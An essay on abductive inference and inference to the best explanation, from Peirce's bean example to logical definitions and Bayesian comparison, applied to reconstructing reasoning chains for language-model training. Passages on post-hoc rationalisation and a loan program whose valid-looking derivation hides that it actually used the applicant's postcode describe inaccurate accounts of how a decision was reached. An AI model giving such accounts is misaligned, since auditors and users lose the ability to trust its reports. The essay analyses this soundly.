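# Abductive inference and the reconstruction of reasoning from a known answer

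## Deduction, induction and abduction

Abduction is inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Someone who sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained has made an abduction, and so has a doctor who suspects a disease from a patient's symptoms. The American philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the term in his writings on the logic of science, and he kept revising what he meant by it over a career of more than fifty years. Philosophers usually treat it as one of three main kinds of inference, alongside deduction and induction.

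The standard examples of abduction involve inferring a hidden cause, such as a disease or an undiscovered planet. Abduction also applies when the answer to a question is known but the reasoning that leads to it is missing. For example, a student might look up an answer at the back of a textbook and then try to work out how to reach it. Researchers face the same problem when they have large collections of questions and answers and want to train an AI system on the steps in between, which nobody wrote down.

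### Rule, case and result

Peirce set out the three kinds of inference in the *Popular Science Monthly* in August 1878, using three statements about a bag of beans. The *rule* is that every bean in this bag is white. The *case* is that this handful of beans came from this bag. The *result* is that this handful is white. In each kind of inference, two of the statements are premises and the other is the conclusion.

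| Kind of inference | Taken as given | Concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule and case | Result: this handful is white |
| Induction | Case and result | Rule: every bean in this bag is white |
| Hypothesis (later "abduction") | Rule and result | Case: this handful came from this bag |

In a deduction, the premises guarantee the conclusion. If a bag holds only white beans and a handful came from it, the handful must be white. Induction offers no such guarantee. Someone who draws a handful from a bag of unknown contents and finds only white beans may conclude that the rest are white too, but a single black bean left in the bag would make that conclusion false. Peirce also allowed for proportions, so a handful that is two-thirds white supports the conclusion that about two-thirds of the beans in the bag are white.

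To illustrate hypothesis, Peirce imagined walking into a room that contains several bags of different beans. A handful of white beans lies on the table. He finds that one of the bags contains only white beans and infers, "as a probability, or as a fair guess", that the handful came from it. He might be wrong, because somebody could have picked the white beans out of a mixed bag or brought them in from the kitchen.

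Induction and abduction both yield conclusions that go beyond their premises, and in 1878 Peirce distinguished them by the kind of conclusion drawn. In induction, we infer that unexamined cases resemble the examined ones, such as that the remaining beans in a bag are the same color as those sampled. In abduction, which Peirce then called hypothesis, we infer a fact of a different kind from those observed, often one that nobody could observe directly. For example, we infer from fossil fish found far inland that the sea once covered the land, and from many documents and monuments that Napoleon existed.

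The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) instead distinguishes abduction from induction by whether the reasoner appeals to explanation. If 96 percent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, the inference that she speaks both rests on the statistic alone and is inductive. A person who has seen many gray elephants and no others might conclude that all elephants are gray because that would best explain the sightings. This is abduction, even though the premises are much like those in Peirce's example of the handful of beans, so the distinction is less clear than it appears in the table.

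Peirce lost some confidence in the scheme. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he told his audience that he had once been so preoccupied with induction that he forgot what was distinctive about abduction. Mousa Mohammadian reports in *Abduction* that Peirce was blunter in 1902, when he wrote that he had committed a "capital error" by treating the forms of the syllogism as more fundamental than they are. The bean example is still a good introduction to the subject, but few real abductions start from such a clear rule.

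### A reason to suspect

In his Harvard lectures of 1903, in the passage printed as *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, Peirce gave a more general pattern, and it is the one that later writers usually quote:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

In the bean example, C is the white handful on the table, A is the supposition that it came from the bag of white beans, and the rule about the bag supplies step 2. But the pattern no longer requires a general rule known in advance, because A can be any supposition that would make C unremarkable.

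In *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), Peirce explained why surprise matters in learning. An expected event, he said, strengthens the habits of thought behind the expectation and teaches nothing new, while a surprise disturbs those habits and makes the person feel the need for a new idea.

Abduction is meant to yield a weak conclusion, one asserted, in Peirce's words, "only problematically or conjecturally". This is partly because A does not follow from "if A, then C" together with "C". Rain makes a lawn wet, but so does a sprinkler. Deducing A in this way is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Peirce's pattern avoids the fallacy because it concludes A only as a conjecture. He held that a weak argument is still logical, provided its conclusion is stated no more strongly than the argument supports.

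The other part is the number of candidates. Mohammadian quotes Peirce's example of a physicist who comes across a new phenomenon in the laboratory. Peirce asks how the physicist knows that the conjunctions of the planets have nothing to do with it, or that the dowager empress of China did not cause it by pronouncing a mystical word a year earlier. He reckoned that people could make "trillions of trillions of hypotheses", only one of which is true. With enough imagination, any of them could satisfy step 2. Peirce thought people had an instinct for guessing that brings the physicist close to the right hypothesis within a dozen tries, but he did not think this established the guess, which must still be tested. Deduction derives predictions from the hypothesis, and induction (in Peirce's later use of the word) checks them by experiment.

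In 1878, Peirce set out three rules for testing a hypothesis fairly. The inquirer should state the hypothesis as a question before making the observations that test it, avoid testing only the kind of prediction on which it already does well, and record failures as well as successes. These rules imply that the fact that prompted a hypothesis cannot also be used to test it.

The pattern also doesn't explain where A comes from. Peirce called abduction the only logical operation that introduces a new idea, yet A already appears in step 2, so a person must have thought of it before drawing the inference. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this objection in 1958, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* recounts. Frankfurt considered whether the pattern might instead filter the hypotheses people have already thought of, picking out those that deserve investigation. He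 rejected that reading too, arguing that infinitely many hypotheses could account for a given fact, so the filter would exclude almost none of them. *Peirce on Abduction* replies that a hypothesis can entail a fact without explaining it satisfactorily, and that perhaps only a handful of hypotheses do explain it. This reply works if "a matter of course" means "satisfactorily explained", but it is unclear whether Peirce meant this. Even so, passing the filter justifies only investigating a hypothesis, not accepting it.

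### Proposing a hypothesis and accepting one

In 1965 the American philosopher Gilbert Harman described an inference that goes further, which he named inference to the best explanation. Its premise is that one hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other would, and its conclusion is that the hypothesis is true. The book chapter *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* stresses that Harman was after *warranted* inference, which gives a person good grounds for belief. He therefore required that the person "must be able to reject all such alternative hypotheses" before drawing the conclusion. He wrote two sentences on how to judge which hypothesis is better, and included simplicity and plausibility among the considerations.

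One of Peirce's stories shows the difference. He once landed at a seaport in a Turkish province and met a man on horseback, with four horsemen around him holding a canopy over his head. Peirce could think of nobody but the governor who would receive such an honor, so he inferred that this was the governor. The guess is complete as an abduction because it would explain what he saw, and he could then test it by asking someone. To satisfy Harman, he would first have to rule out other explanations, such as that the man was a visiting prince or a bridegroom.

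Harman's requirement concerns when a person is justified in believing something, and it need not describe how anyone actually reasons. The same chapter discusses a stock example in which a walker sees footprints on a beach and infers that somebody passed by. Physics permits stranger causes, including the radioactive decay of foot-shaped patches of sand. A walker who has never heard of radioactive decay cannot have ruled it out, even unconsciously, but still makes the inference.

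Writers nevertheless routinely conflate the two ideas, and Harman is partly responsible. In a passage reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*, he wrote that his inference "corresponds approximately" to what others had called abduction, and that he preferred his own term because the alternatives were misleading. Peirce added to the confusion by describing abduction in one place as forming a hypothesis and in another as choosing one. Mohammadian traces a further, historical reason to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who in 1938 separated the "context of discovery", in which scientists come up with theories, from the "context of justification", in which they assess them. Reichenbach assigned discovery to psychology and cited Peirce's abduction as a case of confusing the two contexts. After that, philosophers who worked on explanatory inference mostly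 studied the acceptance of hypotheses.

Specialists disagree about how much Peirce's abduction has in common with inference to the best explanation. McAuliffe (2015), in *How did Abduction Get Confused with Inference to the Best Explanation?*, and Campos, in *On the distinction between Peirce's abduction and Lipton's inference to the best explanation*, both deny that Peirce's idea is even a forerunner of the modern one. Mohammadian takes a middle position, which seems better supported. Peirce did want inquirers to rank their hypotheses, partly by simplicity and breadth of scope, which modern philosophers also list as marks of a good explanation. But for Peirce, a high rank meant that a hypothesis was worth testing early, given the money, time and effort required. He wrote that abduction merely puts a hypothesis on the "docket of cases to be tried". In inference to the best explanation, a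 high rank is a reason to accept the hypothesis.

AI research has inherited the confusion over what "abduction" means. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring the 'Why'*, surveyed work on abduction in language models and found that some researchers use the word for selecting an explanation from a fixed list, and others for writing one from scratch. To resolve this, they define abduction as a process with two stages, generation and selection. The older terms draw the same distinction with less risk of confusion if "abduction" means proposing a hypothesis and "inference to the best explanation" means accepting one over its available rivals.

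### An answer without its steps

The question "In which country was the director of *Alien* born?" can be answered from three pieces of evidence: Ridley Scott directed *Alien*, he was born in South Shields, and South Shields is in England. The answer is England. Let x be the question, e the evidence, y the known answer, and z the reasoning chain, which is the sequence of intermediate steps between the question and its answer. In this example, x, e and y are given, and z is missing.

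An obvious candidate for z goes from the film to Scott, then to South Shields, and then to England. Each step comes from e and supplies what the next one needs.

A rival line of reasoning is that the crew filmed *Alien* in England, so the answer is England. The premise is true, since the crew shot the film at Shepperton Studios, outside London, and the answer is also correct. But where a crew shoots a film does not determine where its director was born. The same reasoning would wrongly give the United States for *Blade Runner*, which Scott shot mostly in the Los Angeles area.

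In Peirce's pattern, y can take the place of the surprising fact and a chain of reasoning the place of A. "England" would follow as a matter of course whether the reasoning ran through Scott's birthplace or the filming location. The pattern therefore gives reason to suspect that either chain was the one used, but no ground for choosing between them. Peirce had observed in 1878 that people adopt a hypothesis partly because the contrary hypothesis would probably have led to different results. That support is absent here, because the rival chain leads to the same result. Ending in "England" does not count in favor of either chain, because whoever writes a chain with the answer in view knows beforehand where it has to end. Preferring the chain through Scott's birthplace, South Shields, requires an inference to the best explanation, which needs some standard for comparing the chains. For instance,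 this chain could be preferred because it relies on the evidence supplied, while its rival needs a fact from outside.

The example differs from Peirce's cases in two ways. Peirce starts from a surprising fact, whereas the answer "England" is unsurprising and only lacks an account of how to reach it. Peirce's hypotheses also add a fact, such as the origin of the beans. Here e already contains every fact the good chain needs, and z only selects and orders them. The good chain is a deduction from the evidence to the answer, and the abduction is working backwards from the answer to guess which deduction to make. Real evidence is seldom so compact. It may include irrelevant facts, such as the film's composer and release date, and omit a necessary one, such as the fact that South Shields is in England.

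### Language models and the data that train them

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any stretch of text it computes how probable each possible next token is. The probability of a whole text w₁, w₂, …, wₙ is then a product:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". After "Ridley Scott was born in South", a good model gives "Shields" a high probability. Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters, often many billions of numbers, so that it assigns higher probability to the text in a very large collection. To generate text, the program draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Because each token is drawn at random, the same question can produce different text on different runs.

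When a language model writes the reasoning chain z, z is a chain of thought, meaning text that sets out intermediate steps before the answer. Each token depends on the text before it, so writing "Scott was born in South Shields" can raise the probability that "England" follows.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. If an example contains only the question about *Alien* and its answer, fine-tuning makes "England" more probable after that question. If the example also contains the steps, fine-tuning makes each token of the steps more probable too, whether they go through South Shields or through the film studio.

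Most datasets supply answers without steps, largely because steps cost more to collect. An answer such as "England" is short, and a program can check it by comparing two strings. Many answers already exist in exam keys, quiz archives and hospital records, because people tend to keep an outcome and discard the working. Collecting steps means paying someone who understands the subject to write them out. Two competent writers will produce different chains of steps for the same question, so there is no single text to compare against, and checking a chain means reading it. Marking the passages that support an answer is quicker than writing out an argument, and some question-answering datasets include such marks, so e can be available when z is not.

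## What a reconstructed chain of reasoning can claim

A person or a program can write a reasoning chain for a question whose answer is already known. What we can claim for the chain depends on what was missing: a premise that the evidence lacked, a route from complete evidence to the answer, or a record of how somebody actually reached the answer. People call supplying any of these "reconstruction", but the same chain can succeed at one task and fail at another.

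### Premise, derivation and history

A set of statements *entails* another statement if that statement cannot be false when everything in the set is true. Here y stands for the answer written as a full sentence, such as "the director of *Alien* was born in England".

A *missing premise* is a statement H, consistent with the evidence e, such that e and H together entail y although e alone does not. People supply one whenever they fill in the unstated part of an argument. For example, "Socrates is human, so he is mortal" leaves out the premise that all humans are mortal. But this definition is too easy to satisfy. "If Socrates is human, he is mortal" also fills the gap, and so does "Socrates is mortal", which repeats the conclusion. A useful H needs some independent support, as "all humans are mortal" has from the deaths of other people.

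In the search for a *sufficient derivation*, e already entails y. The task is to find a sequence of statements z₁, …, zₙ that ends in y, where each statement either comes from e or follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule of inference. Anyone who knows the rules can check the sequence, whether or not anyone has thought of it before.

The *actual history* is the series of steps that a particular reasoner, human or machine, took to reach y. Such histories contain hunches, abandoned attempts, mistakes and facts from outside e. An account that replaces a lucky guess with a valid proof may be better reasoning, but it is a less accurate record of how the reasoner reached y.

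The *Alien* example can illustrate each task. If the evidence omits the fact that South Shields is in England, an atlas can supply this missing premise. The premise "Every film director was born in England" would also yield the answer, but it is false. The rival chain through the filming location also lacks a premise, and completing it would require the false claim that directors are always born in the country where they film. Writing out this premise shows that the rival is a spurious chain, meaning one that reaches the right answer through steps that do not support it.

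When all three facts are given, only the route from them to the answer is missing, and more than one route is sufficient. One chain goes from the film to Scott, then to South Shields, then to England. Another starts with the fact that South Shields is in England, so anyone born there was born in England, and then adds that Scott was born there and directed *Alien*. Strictly, both chains also rely on the principle that a person born in a town was born in the country that contains it. The evidence entails the answer if that principle counts as a rule of inference, but is missing a premise if the principle counts as one. The border between the two tasks therefore depends on how much general knowledge we take for granted.

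An answer does not show how someone actually reached it. A quiz contestant who answers "England" may have reasoned from Ridley Scott's birth in South Shields, remembered his accent from an interview, reasoned badly from the filming location, or guessed. Some questions have no history of reasoning to recover. A dataset builder can make the *Alien* question by joining "Who directed *Alien*?" to "In which country was Ridley Scott born?", and perhaps nobody has ever reasoned from the whole question to its answer.

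### Analysis and synthesis

Greek geometers had a method that started from the result. Pappus of Alexandria described it in the fourth century in his *Mathematical Collection*, and MacTutor's *Pappus on analysis and synthesis in geometry* gives the passage in English. In *analysis*, which Pappus called "solution backwards", the geometer assumes the thing sought, asks what it would result from, and repeats the question for each answer until he reaches something already known. In *synthesis*, he starts from the known thing and reverses the steps.

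To construct an equilateral triangle on a given line segment AB, a geometer begins the analysis by supposing that the triangle already exists and calling its third corner C. Since AC is as long as AB, C must lie on the circle around A that passes through B. Since BC is as long as AB, C must also lie on the circle around B that passes through A. He knows how to draw both circles. For the synthesis, he draws them, marks C at a point where they cross, and joins C to A and B. AC equals AB because both are radii of the circle around A, and BC equals AB because both are radii of the circle around B, so all three sides are equal.

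The analysis assumes that the triangle exists, but the synthesis does not, so the finished argument is not circular. Similarly, someone may use the answer "England" to find a chain of reasoning, provided that no step of the finished chain depends on knowing the answer.

The forward pass is also necessary because not every inference works in reverse. Suppose someone wants to show that 2 = −2. Squaring both sides gives 4 = 4, which is true, but 4 = 4 does not imply that 2 = −2. Pappus seems to overlook this when he writes that the thing sought is true if the analysis arrives at something true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Conceptions of Analysis* describes two ways to defend him. One is to translate his word *akolouthōn* as "concomitants", things that go together, rather than "consequences". The other is to keep "consequences" but argue that the steps in a geometrical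 analysis normally work in both directions, which the synthesis then confirms. On either reading, the synthesis proves the result.

Historians also disagree about what the geometers were analysing. Hintikka and Remes (1974), in *Analysis as Analysis of Figures*, argued that Greek geometers analysed figures by studying how their parts depend on one another. That often meant drawing auxiliary lines, which the problem does not mention but the solution needs, like the two circles above. Hintikka and Remes rejected the common view that analysis divides one large deductive leap, from axioms to theorem, into small steps, and called this emphasis "badly misleading" as an account of Greek practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they may have overcorrected, but agrees that analysing figures was essential.

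The auxiliary lines show that finding a sufficient derivation can take more than ordering the given facts. In the *Alien* example, e names every person and place the chain needs. But a geometry problem may entail its solution and still contain no hint of the circle the solver has to draw.

The triangle also shows how easily readers can overlook a missing premise. Euclid opens the *Elements* with this construction, but his postulates do not guarantee that the two circles cross. The diagram shows them crossing, and readers long accepted the proof as complete. Modern versions of Euclid's geometry add an axiom to fill the gap.

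### Published proofs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Euclid presupposed the method of analysis but set out his proofs synthetically. Textbooks still present proofs this way. Suppose a student has to prove that 5x is within any chosen distance ε of 10 if x is close enough to 2. The textbook proof begins, "Let δ = ε/5." If x is within δ of 2, then 5x is within 5δ = ε of 10. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show how ε/5 was found. Its author probably started from the desired conclusion and divided by five, so the printed order reverses the order of discovery.

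Reichenbach, in *Experience and Prediction*, called the tidied version a "rational reconstruction". He defined it as the form in which people communicate their thinking rather than the form in which they "subjectively" perform it. One of his examples was the way a mathematician publishes a new demonstration, which he said would "almost" correspond to a rational reconstruction. He based his distinction between the contexts of discovery and justification on this difference.

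A published proof is therefore a sufficient derivation, but usually not a history of how the result was found. Nobody considers this dishonest, because mathematicians do not present proofs as histories. But a text with the same logical content can also claim to describe how the writer reached the answer. "I first looked for the director, and that led me to South Shields" is a claim about the writer that could be false even if every fact about Scott is right. If the writer had looked up the answer beforehand, the sentence would be a post-hoc rationalisation, meaning a chain of reasoning written to justify an answer already fixed but presented as if it had led there.

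### Chess positions and their pasts

Sometimes an outcome does reveal its history. Chess enthusiasts compose problems in *retrograde analysis*, in which the solver works out which moves led to a position. In one that Éric Angelini published in 1995, it is Black's turn, and the solver must find White's last move. The white king is on the square e5. On almost every neighboring square it could have come from, it would have been in check from two pieces at once, in a way no legal move could have produced.

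The exception is f5, where a double check is possible if a black pawn has just captured *en passant*, taking a pawn that had just advanced two squares. White must therefore have just moved a pawn from g2 to g4. Before that move, a black bishop on h3 was already attacking the king on f5, and Black could only have given that check by moving a knight out of the bishop's path, from g4 to e5. So White's last move was to capture that knight with the king.

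Here the solver can deduce the actual history. Every alternative can be ruled out because the rules list all the legal moves, the diagram shows the exact position, and the problem assumes that both players obeyed the rules, whether or not they played well. Even so, the solution covers only the last few moves and doesn't establish whether the knight captured something when it landed on e5.

Other positions could have arisen in more than one way. In a problem by W. Langstaff from 1922, White has to force checkmate in two moves. Black last moved either the king or rook, or a pawn from g7 to g5, and nothing on the board shows which. If Black moved the king or rook, Black can no longer castle, and White wins by advancing the king. If Black moved the pawn, White wins by capturing it en passant. The solution gives both lines of play.

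In a related kind of puzzle, the *proof game*, the solver must find a game that reaches a given position in a stated number of moves. Such a game proves that the position is legal, but not that anyone who reached the position got there that way. Even when the puzzle has only one solution, that solution is unique only for the stated number of moves, and the players might have taken longer.

The quiz contestant's answer is much less informative than Angelini's diagram. No rules limit what the contestant could have thought, so we can't eliminate every possibility but one, and we can infer almost nothing from the word "England" about whatever came before it.

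### How-possibly and how-actually

Philosophers of science draw a related distinction between explaining how something could have happened and explaining how it did. It goes back to 1957, when the philosopher of history William Dray responded to Carl Hempel's theory that a scientific explanation derives an event from general laws and so shows why it had to occur. According to *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology* (Pearson, 2018), Dray thought that people sometimes want an explanation "because what happened seemed impossible". The explanation then only has to remove that impression. In one of Dray's examples, listeners to a baseball broadcast hear that a fielder caught a ball twenty feet up, at the top of a fence, and are baffled until they learn that there was a ladder. The ladder explains how the catch was possible without showing that it had to happen.

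Dray held that such a *how-possibly* explanation can be complete, because it answers its own question in full. Many later philosophers have disagreed. Robert Brandon, writing about evolution in 1990, treated how-possibly explanations as unfinished *how-actually* explanations, which fall short in evidence. To explain fully how a trait arose as an adaptation, he wanted five kinds of evidence:

- that selection had acted on the trait;
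- an ecological reason for that selection;
- that the trait is heritable;
- information about the structure of the population, such as the flow of genes within it;
- which forms of the trait are ancestral and which came later.

An account with only some of these explains how the trait could have arisen. David Resnik also considered how-possibly explanations incomplete, though often because they lacked explanatory factors rather than evidence. He valued them as guides to further research.

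Patrick Forber partly sided with Dray in 2010. Some evolutionary models do not describe any particular population and aim only to show that an outcome is consistent with certain assumptions. Forber argued that explanations based on these models are complete once they have shown this. Pearson finds Forber's view too narrow and argues that completeness depends on the context, including what the audience wants to know. *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* (2011) also avoids a single definition. It distinguishes epistemic, modal and ontic versions, and says that all three have a place in science.

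The dispute is easier to settle for reconstructed chains, because we can state the question. If the question is how one could get from the evidence to "England", the chain through South Shields answers it completely. If the question is how the contestant got there, the same chain is a how-possibly explanation in Brandon's sense and needs more evidence about the contestant, which her notes or the list of pages she had just read might provide. Making the derivation clearer or more rigorous would not help. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) discusses a similar claim by the philosopher Emily Sullivan, that a machine-learning model used in science provides only how-possibly explanations of a phenomenon until scientists have reduced the uncertainty about how the model relates to that phenomenon.

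A sufficient derivation establishes that the answer is true if the evidence is true, but it shows only that somebody might have reasoned that way.

### The proof-search objection

If the evidence e already entails the answer y, finding the route between them may not involve abduction, because an abduction goes beyond its premises. H goes beyond e when it supplies a missing premise, but if e entails y, no H is needed, and the chain only makes explicit what e already implied. Computer scientists call the search for such a chain proof search. A theorem-proving program often works backwards from the statement it has to prove, and this does not make its proof a conjecture. The objection applies to *From Evidence to Trajectory* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025), which calls the construction of reasoning chains abductive but favors chains that are "minimally sufficient" given the evidence.

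Proof search involves guessing too. A geometer who draws a circle is guessing that it will help, but the finished proof shows whether it did, and nothing in the result is conjectural. Peirce's inquirer, however, can only suspect that the beans came from a particular bag until someone finds more evidence.

A better reply is that e may entail y in several ways, and entailment does not determine which one the question calls for. Aristotle noticed that a valid argument need not explain anything. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, one argument infers that the planets are near from the fact that they do not twinkle, and another infers that they do not twinkle from the fact that they are near. Aristotle counted both as valid, but he thought that only the second gives "the reason why", since the planets do not twinkle because they are near, and not the other way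 round. One could also derive that the planets do not twinkle from the testimony of an astronomer who is always right, but this would not explain why they don't.

The *Alien* question allows a similar choice if the evidence also includes a list of directors born in England, with Scott's name on it. One derivation uses the list, and another uses his birthplace, South Shields. Both are valid and relevant. Someone who says the question calls for the second is hypothesizing about its purpose, perhaps that the author wanted to test whether people can combine a biography with geography. This hypothesis goes beyond e, and the author could tell us it is wrong.

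The reply shows only that one part of the task, inferring what the questioner wants, is abductive. The main evidence for that inference is the wording of the question and the passages that someone marked as relevant. The answer "England" adds little, because both derivations end there. The reply fails when any valid derivation will do, or when there is only one apart from trivial changes of order, as is nearly the case with the original three facts about Scott. The objection is then right, and "abductive" describes at most the habit of starting from the answer. The word is fully accurate when the evidence is incomplete, which is common in real datasets, or when the chain makes a claim about what somebody intended or thought.

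### What to ask of a training set and of an audit

A training set needs derivations that are sufficient to establish their answers. A chain can help a model answer new questions even if nobody ever reasoned that way, just as a student can learn long division without knowing how anyone discovered it. Where the evidence is incomplete, the training set also needs the missing premise, and someone has to check that it is true. If the premise is false, fine-tuning will make it more probable along with the right answer.

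But some sufficient derivations are more useful for training than others. The chain that begins with South Shields is valid, but the question mentions only a film, so a solver would have no reason to start there. A search model trained on it would learn to begin with a search that makes sense only to someone who already knows where the chain leads. "Let δ = ε/5" has the same defect. For training, each step should be one that a solver could have chosen with the information available at that point. This requirement also narrows the choice between derivations without guessing what the question's author had in mind.

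An audit of how a particular decision came about needs the decision's actual history. Suppose a bank uses a program to decide on loans, and the program refuses an applicant whose income is below the minimum set by the bank's policy. The refusal follows from the policy and the application form, so anyone could write a valid derivation of it. But the program may have ignored the income and refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode. The derivation would then show that the bank had a legitimate ground for refusing, but it would not show that the program used a different one. To discover that, the auditor would have to examine the program itself, for example by changing only the postcode and running the application again.

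## What makes one explanation better than another

Many useless statements meet the definition of a missing premise. Logicians who study abduction use a stricter definition that excludes most of them. Several explanations often still meet the stricter definition, and choosing between them requires another standard, such as how probable each one is or how much it would explain. Philosophers disagree about whether any such standard justifies believing the explanation it favors.

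### The logical definition

The definition starts from a background theory T, which contains what the reasoner already accepts, an observation O, and a list of statements that the reasoner may assume. A hypothesis H is a set of statements. It explains O if it meets four conditions:

- T and H together entail O.
- T and H are consistent, meaning that they can all be true at once.
- Every statement in H comes from the list.
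- H is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would meet the other three conditions.

*Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (Schmidt, Maizia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Pedro, a sailor who arrives for his usual Wednesday race and finds nobody on the water. T contains three rules: it rains on Wednesdays, there is no race on a calm Wednesday, and there is no race on a stormy Wednesday. The allowed assumptions are that it is Wednesday, that it is calm, that there is a storm and that it is raining. Two hypotheses meet all four conditions, {Wednesday, calm} and {Wednesday, storm}.

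Without the entailment condition, H would not have to account for O. The empty set would then be the only minimal hypothesis because it contains no assumptions, even though it explains nothing.

The consistency condition is needed because a contradiction entails every statement. Suppose T also includes the rule that calm and storm never occur together. Then {calm, storm} contradicts T, so together they entail both that there is no race and that there is one.

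If Pedro could assume anything, he could explain the absence of a race by assuming that there is no race. This hypothesis is consistent, entails O and could hardly be smaller. The list of permitted assumptions rules it out, and also specifies the kind of explanation the reasoner is looking for. A doctor's list, for example, would contain diseases but not the symptoms they are meant to explain.

Without minimality, four more sets would count as explanations under Pedro's original three rules. One is {Wednesday, calm, raining}, although the rain has nothing to do with the missing race.

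Minimality matters especially when a hypothesis can declare exceptions to a rule, because making every object an exception removes any conflict with the rule. Batzoglou (2026), in *ABD*, tested eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. Each problem gave the model several artificial worlds of 9 to 12 objects and a rule that normally holds but that some objects break. The model had to write a single formula that picked out the exceptions in every world. Batzoglou also counted how many exceptions each formula used beyond a minimum calculated by a solver program. Across 600 problems, the strongest of the models that usually wrote valid formulas used about 1 to 1.5 extra exceptions per world. This figure somewhat overstates the models' failure, because the solver could choose the exceptions in each world separately, without finding one formula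 for all of them. But in two of the three versions of the task, the excess roughly doubled when Batzoglou applied the same formulas to new worlds, which suggests that many formulas fitted the original cases without capturing what the exceptions had in common.

A hypothesis is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts, but a minimal hypothesis need not be short. If one disease would cause all three of a patient's symptoms, and three other diseases would cause one symptom each, then the single disease and the set of three are both minimal explanations, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either.

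### Conclusions that new facts can overturn

New information can undermine an abductive conclusion even when everything we knew before is still true. Deduction, by contrast, is monotonic, meaning that adding premises to a valid deduction never makes it invalid. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim and Harry have had a terrible row that ended their friendship, and then somebody sees them jogging together. The best explanation seems to be that they have made up. But if we learn that they are former business partners who still have financial matters to discuss, we may no longer be entitled to that conclusion.

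We can use the four conditions to see how new facts affect an explanation. New facts cannot break the entailment, because whatever follows from T and H still follows when T grows. They can make H inconsistent with T, as when Pedro sees the club's flags hanging limp and rules out a storm. They can also make H unnecessary. If Pedro learns that the club has canceled every race this month, T alone entails O, and the minimal hypothesis is the empty set. In the case of Tim and Harry, the new fact does neither. A reconciliation would still explain the jogging, but there is now a serious alternative.

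Likewise, a reconstructed premise in a reasoning chain may be the best available given three documents but untenable once a fourth is added.

### How hard explanations are to find

In 1995 Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob worked out how difficult these tasks are for a computer when T can be any formula built from "and", "or" and "not". *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) restates their main results.

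Even checking a proposed H is hard. To show that T and H are consistent, a program must find an assignment of true or false to each basic statement that makes both T and H true. To show that they entail O, it must establish that every such assignment also makes O true. Nobody knows a method that does either quickly for every input, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

Finding out whether O has any explanation is harder still, because the program must also search through the possible hypotheses. A list of 30 statements yields more than a billion sets. No known search method would always be fast, even if every question about consistency and entailment could be answered instantly. Deciding whether every explanation contains a particular statement is about as difficult.

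These results concern the worst case, and Schmidt and colleagues note that modern solvers can still handle such problems. Restricting T also helps. Bart Selman and Hector Levesque showed in 1990 that, in certain cases where all the rules have the form "if A and B, then C", a program can quickly determine whether an explanation exists, but finding one that contains a particular statement is still hard. So even when a program can easily produce an explanation, it may be hard to determine whether the one a person has in mind is among the possibilities.

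Schmidt and colleagues study facets, which are statements that belong to some minimal explanations but not all. In Pedro's case, calm and storm are facets. Wednesday belongs to both explanations, so he can accept that it is Wednesday without deciding about the weather. To decide about the weather, he needs information about how likely calm and storm are.

### Comparing hypotheses by probability

Bayes's theorem, a basic result of probability theory, gives the probability of a hypothesis in light of an observation:

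P(H | O) = P(O | H) × P(H) / P(O)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before the observation. P(O | H) is the likelihood, the probability that H gives to the observation, and P(H | O) is the posterior. P(O) is the same for every hypothesis, so for a comparison we can leave it out:

P(H | O) is proportional to P(O | H) × P(H)

If we take T for granted, and T and H together entail O, the likelihood is 1. Both of Pedro's explanations therefore have a likelihood of 1, so only their priors can make one more probable than the other. If calm Wednesdays are three times as common as stormy ones, calm weather is three times as probable an explanation as a storm.

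The theorem also covers hypotheses that make an observation probable without entailing it, or that make it less improbable than their rivals do. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, imagines a geological theory that gives a 10% chance of an earthquake in a certain city next week, while every other theory gives less than 0.00001%. The new theory makes an earthquake unlikely, but if one happens, the ratio of that theory's probability to any rival's grows more than a millionfold.

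Ordinary reasoning about explanations can follow the same pattern without numbers. Dellsén recounts an example by the philosopher Samir Okasha, in which a doctor examines an injured child and considers a pulled muscle and a torn ligament. The doctor favors the torn ligament because young children often tear ligaments but rarely pull muscles, and because the symptoms are just what a torn ligament would produce. The first reason concerns the priors and the second concerns the likelihoods. Together they show that a torn ligament is more probable than a pulled muscle, but not that it is probable, because the child may have some other injury.

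### The likeliest and the loveliest

The philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished two senses of the "best" explanation in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991). The *likeliest* explanation is the one most probably true, while the *loveliest* is the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true. One of his examples, borrowed from Molière, is that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power", which just means a power to put people to sleep. This explanation is very likely but not at all lovely. A conspiracy theory can be lovely, because it traces dozens of odd events to a single cause, and still almost certainly be false.

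Lipton thought that people judge how likely an explanation is partly by how "lovely" it is, meaning how much understanding it would provide if it were true. If "best" simply meant "most likely", the advice to infer the best explanation wouldn't help anyone work out which explanation is most likely. But Lipton's version needs a reason to think that lovelier explanations are true more often.

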